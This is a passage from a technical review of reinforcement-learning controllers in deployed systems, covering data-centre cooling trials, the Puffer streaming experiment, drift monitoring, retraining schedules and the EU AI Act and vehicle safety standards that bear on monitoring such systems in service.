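The policy and the ordinary controllers were compared over periods with similar server loads, but they were not alternated daily. In the longest comparison, the policy ran for two weeks, then the ordinary controllers ran for two. Weather or other changes between the periods could have affected the result, so this evidence is somewhat weaker than that from the Trane sites.

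The policy ran for more than 2,000 hours without breaking a temperature limit. If violations occur independently at a constant rate, the true rate could still be as high as about one every four weeks, at 95 per cent confidence. Zhan and colleagues compared several methods in a smaller test room with 22 servers. Two rival learning methods saved energy there but let the room overheat, so energy use alone would have been a poor way to choose a policy.

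In another test, the load on one server rack fell and rose sharply. The learned policy adjusted its cooling unit promptly, while a neighbouring unit under ordinary control barely reacted. The policy receives the servers' power consumption as an input, so the load swing was a change of state, and the test does not show how the policy would respond to a worn fan or a blocked pipe. The system also averages each new command with the previous four, so after a sudden change a new command takes another 20 minutes to have its full effect.

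Zhan and colleagues suggest collecting new records every few months and retraining the policy on them. They do not report whether or when they did this during the trials, and they describe no automatic return to the ordinary controllers in the deployment.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists the need for accurate simulators among the limits on reinforcement learning's successes. The Trane sites and the Chinese data centre are exceptions because their agents learned from the real system. This avoids a simulator's errors, but the data cover only conditions that have already occurred.

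### Puffer: a randomised trial of video streaming

Video streaming provides the strongest comparison, on a real system, between a policy trained in a simulator and simpler methods. For *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020) built Puffer, a public website that streams live television. Puffer randomly assigns each visit to one of several methods for choosing picture quality, without telling viewers which. The main experiment ran for about eight months in 2019 and covered 637,189 streams and 13.1 years of viewing.

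Yan and colleagues compared five methods, including Pensieve, the simulator-trained agent from the offline study of fallback triggers described earlier. They asked Pensieve's developers for advice, trained six versions and deployed the one that did best in preliminary tests. Another method was a simple rule like the fallback in the offline study. Two planning methods predict the network's speed from recent downloads and choose the next few video segments accordingly, one more cautiously than the other. The fifth method, Fugu, uses the same kind of planner with a neural network that predicts download times.

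| Method | Time stalled | Picture quality | Variation in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 dB | 0.74 dB |
| Planner | 0.22% | 16.61 dB | 0.79 dB |
| Simple rule | 0.19% | 16.56 dB | 1.11 dB |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 dB | 1.05 dB |
| Cautious planner | 0.12% | 16.01 dB | 0.98 dB |

Pensieve's picture quality, measured by similarity to the original video, was lower than the simple rule's. Pensieve stalled slightly less, but the difference was within the statistical uncertainty, which was between 13 and 21 per cent of each method's stalling time. Pensieve therefore did not clearly outperform the simple rule, although it had in its developers' own tests.

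The comparison was not entirely even. Pensieve's reward uses bitrate as a proxy for picture quality, while the other methods received a direct measure of quality. Pensieve was also originally developed mainly with a single test video.

Pensieve's training data explain at most part of why it did worse than the simple rule. Yan and colleagues retrained it in simulation on network speeds recorded at Puffer and ran a second trial in early 2020. The new version did better than the original but still significantly worse than the simple rule. Replaying recorded speeds leaves out much of a real network's behaviour, such as varying delays and competing traffic.

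A test with Fugu isolates the effect of the training environment more clearly. Fugu normally learns from real streams on Puffer. When Yan and colleagues trained a version on emulated network connections instead, it performed far worse on Puffer than every other method in that test.

### Whether frequent retraining helped

Yan and colleagues retrained Fugu's network every day on the previous 14 days of data, giving more weight to recent days. This took about six hours on a 48-core server. To test whether daily retraining helped, they randomly assigned viewers to the daily version or to one of four older versions, from February, March, April and May 2019. The comparison covered 490,596 streams between August 2019 and January 2020, by which time the oldest version was 11 months old. They found no benefit.

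By the earlier rule for when retraining is worthwhile, daily retraining was not justified here, because the recoverable loss was too small to measure. But the system apparently had little harmful drift during those months, so the result does not show that old models would still work after a large change. Yan and colleagues warn that Fugu might still fail in unfamiliar conditions. Fugu is also not a reinforcement learning agent, because its network only predicts download times and a conventional planner makes the decisions. Even so, this was a randomised test of retraining frequency on a live system, and none of the cooling trials included one.

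### How long a fall in quality takes to detect

The Puffer data also show how slowly a reward monitor can work. Only 4 per cent of streams in the main experiment stalled, so a method's average depends on a few bad connections. Yan and colleagues calculate that it takes about two years of streamed video to reliably distinguish two methods whose performance differs by 15 per cent.

Puffer served about 60 streams at a time, so it collected two years of video in 12 days. A service with 60 million simultaneous streams, the Puffer team's estimate of YouTube's size, would collect the same amount in about one second. A second of data would not represent a whole day, but a large service could still detect a general fall in quality far sooner than Puffer. A single cooling plant does not have many simultaneous streams of data to combine. An operator with many plants could combine their data to detect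 a fault in shared software, but not wear in one pump.

Fugu offers a faster signal because its network predicts how long the next segment, about two seconds of video, will take to download, and the server soon learns whether the prediction was right. Yan and colleagues deliberately limited machine learning to predictions that they could check soon afterwards. A monitor could track Fugu's prediction errors, like the prediction-error monitors described earlier, but Yan and colleagues do not report one in the published trial.

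### Network policies that are hard to update

Xia, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *GENET*, found similar weaknesses in congestion control, which sets how fast a computer sends data. A policy trained in artificial networks did much worse than a conventional rule on recordings of real ones. Policies trained on recordings of mobile networks also did poorly on wired ones, and vice versa.

Engineers cannot always update a policy easily once it is in use. A congestion-control policy may be part of a computer's operating system, and a streaming policy may be part of a video player. After an alarm, such a system may have to run on a conventional rule for weeks while engineers prepare an update.

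Xia and colleagues try to improve the policy before deployment. Their method searches for network conditions in which the policy falls furthest behind a conventional rule, then adds them to the training. In tests on video streaming, congestion control and distributing requests among servers, this improved performance by 8 to 25 per cent over ordinary training. After a drift alarm, engineers could use the same comparison to find which conditions to train a new policy on, if their simulator can reproduce the change.

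*RLOps* (Li, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) proposes a complete life cycle for learned policies in mobile networks, covering specification, development, deployment, monitoring and security. It recommends digital twins, which are simulated copies of the real network. The proposal is for Open RAN, an approach that lets operators combine radio equipment and software from different companies. The fastest control loop in such a network acts within 10 milliseconds, so a person could not approve each switch to a fallback controller. The paper does not show that operators detect drift successfully in practice.

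### A chemical plant

In 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR announced that a reinforcement learning controller had operated a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points, at a JSR chemical plant for 35 consecutive days. Operators had previously adjusted the column's valves by hand. The plant later adopted the controller for regular use.

A successful run shows that the controller coped with the conditions it encountered. To judge a drift monitor, an engineer would also need to know what changed in the plant during the run and whether anything raised an alarm. A 35-day run in winter would reveal little about seasonal changes or slow wear.

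### What operators publish

The published accounts of the cooling systems and Puffer do not give how many drift alarms occurred, how many were false, how many changes went undetected, or when an alarm led to retraining. Luo and colleagues and Yan and colleagues report retraining daily, but on a fixed schedule. Energy savings at the cooling plants cannot show whether a monitor worked, because a plant can save energy for months without one if no harmful drift occurs.

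Maintenance records could fill much of this gap. Each chiller cleaning, sensor recalibration and software update has a known date, so engineers could check whether a monitor raised an alarm soon afterwards. If it raised an alarm within a day for 9 of 12 such changes, the operator could estimate its detection rate and delay. The estimate would apply mainly to sudden changes, since gradual fouling has no clear starting date.

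Researchers could also run a monitor on the data that Yan and colleagues publish from Puffer, which include the size of each video segment, its download time and the state of the connection. They could measure how often the monitor raises an alarm, but they would still need independent information about when the network changed.

### Rules for monitoring in service

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. They must also report serious incidents. According to the *National Law Review* (July 2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. A cooling controller that only saves energy would probably not count as high-risk, but a safety component in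 a heating or electricity network could. For cars, the standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when no part is faulty, and under it manufacturers should keep looking for unknown hazards once vehicles are on the road. The more recent ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI components in vehicles. Changing dynamics fall under these duties when they affect safety or compliance, but the AI Act and ISO 21448 set no maximum detection delay or false-alarm rate, so manufacturers have to choose these limits and justify them for the particular system.
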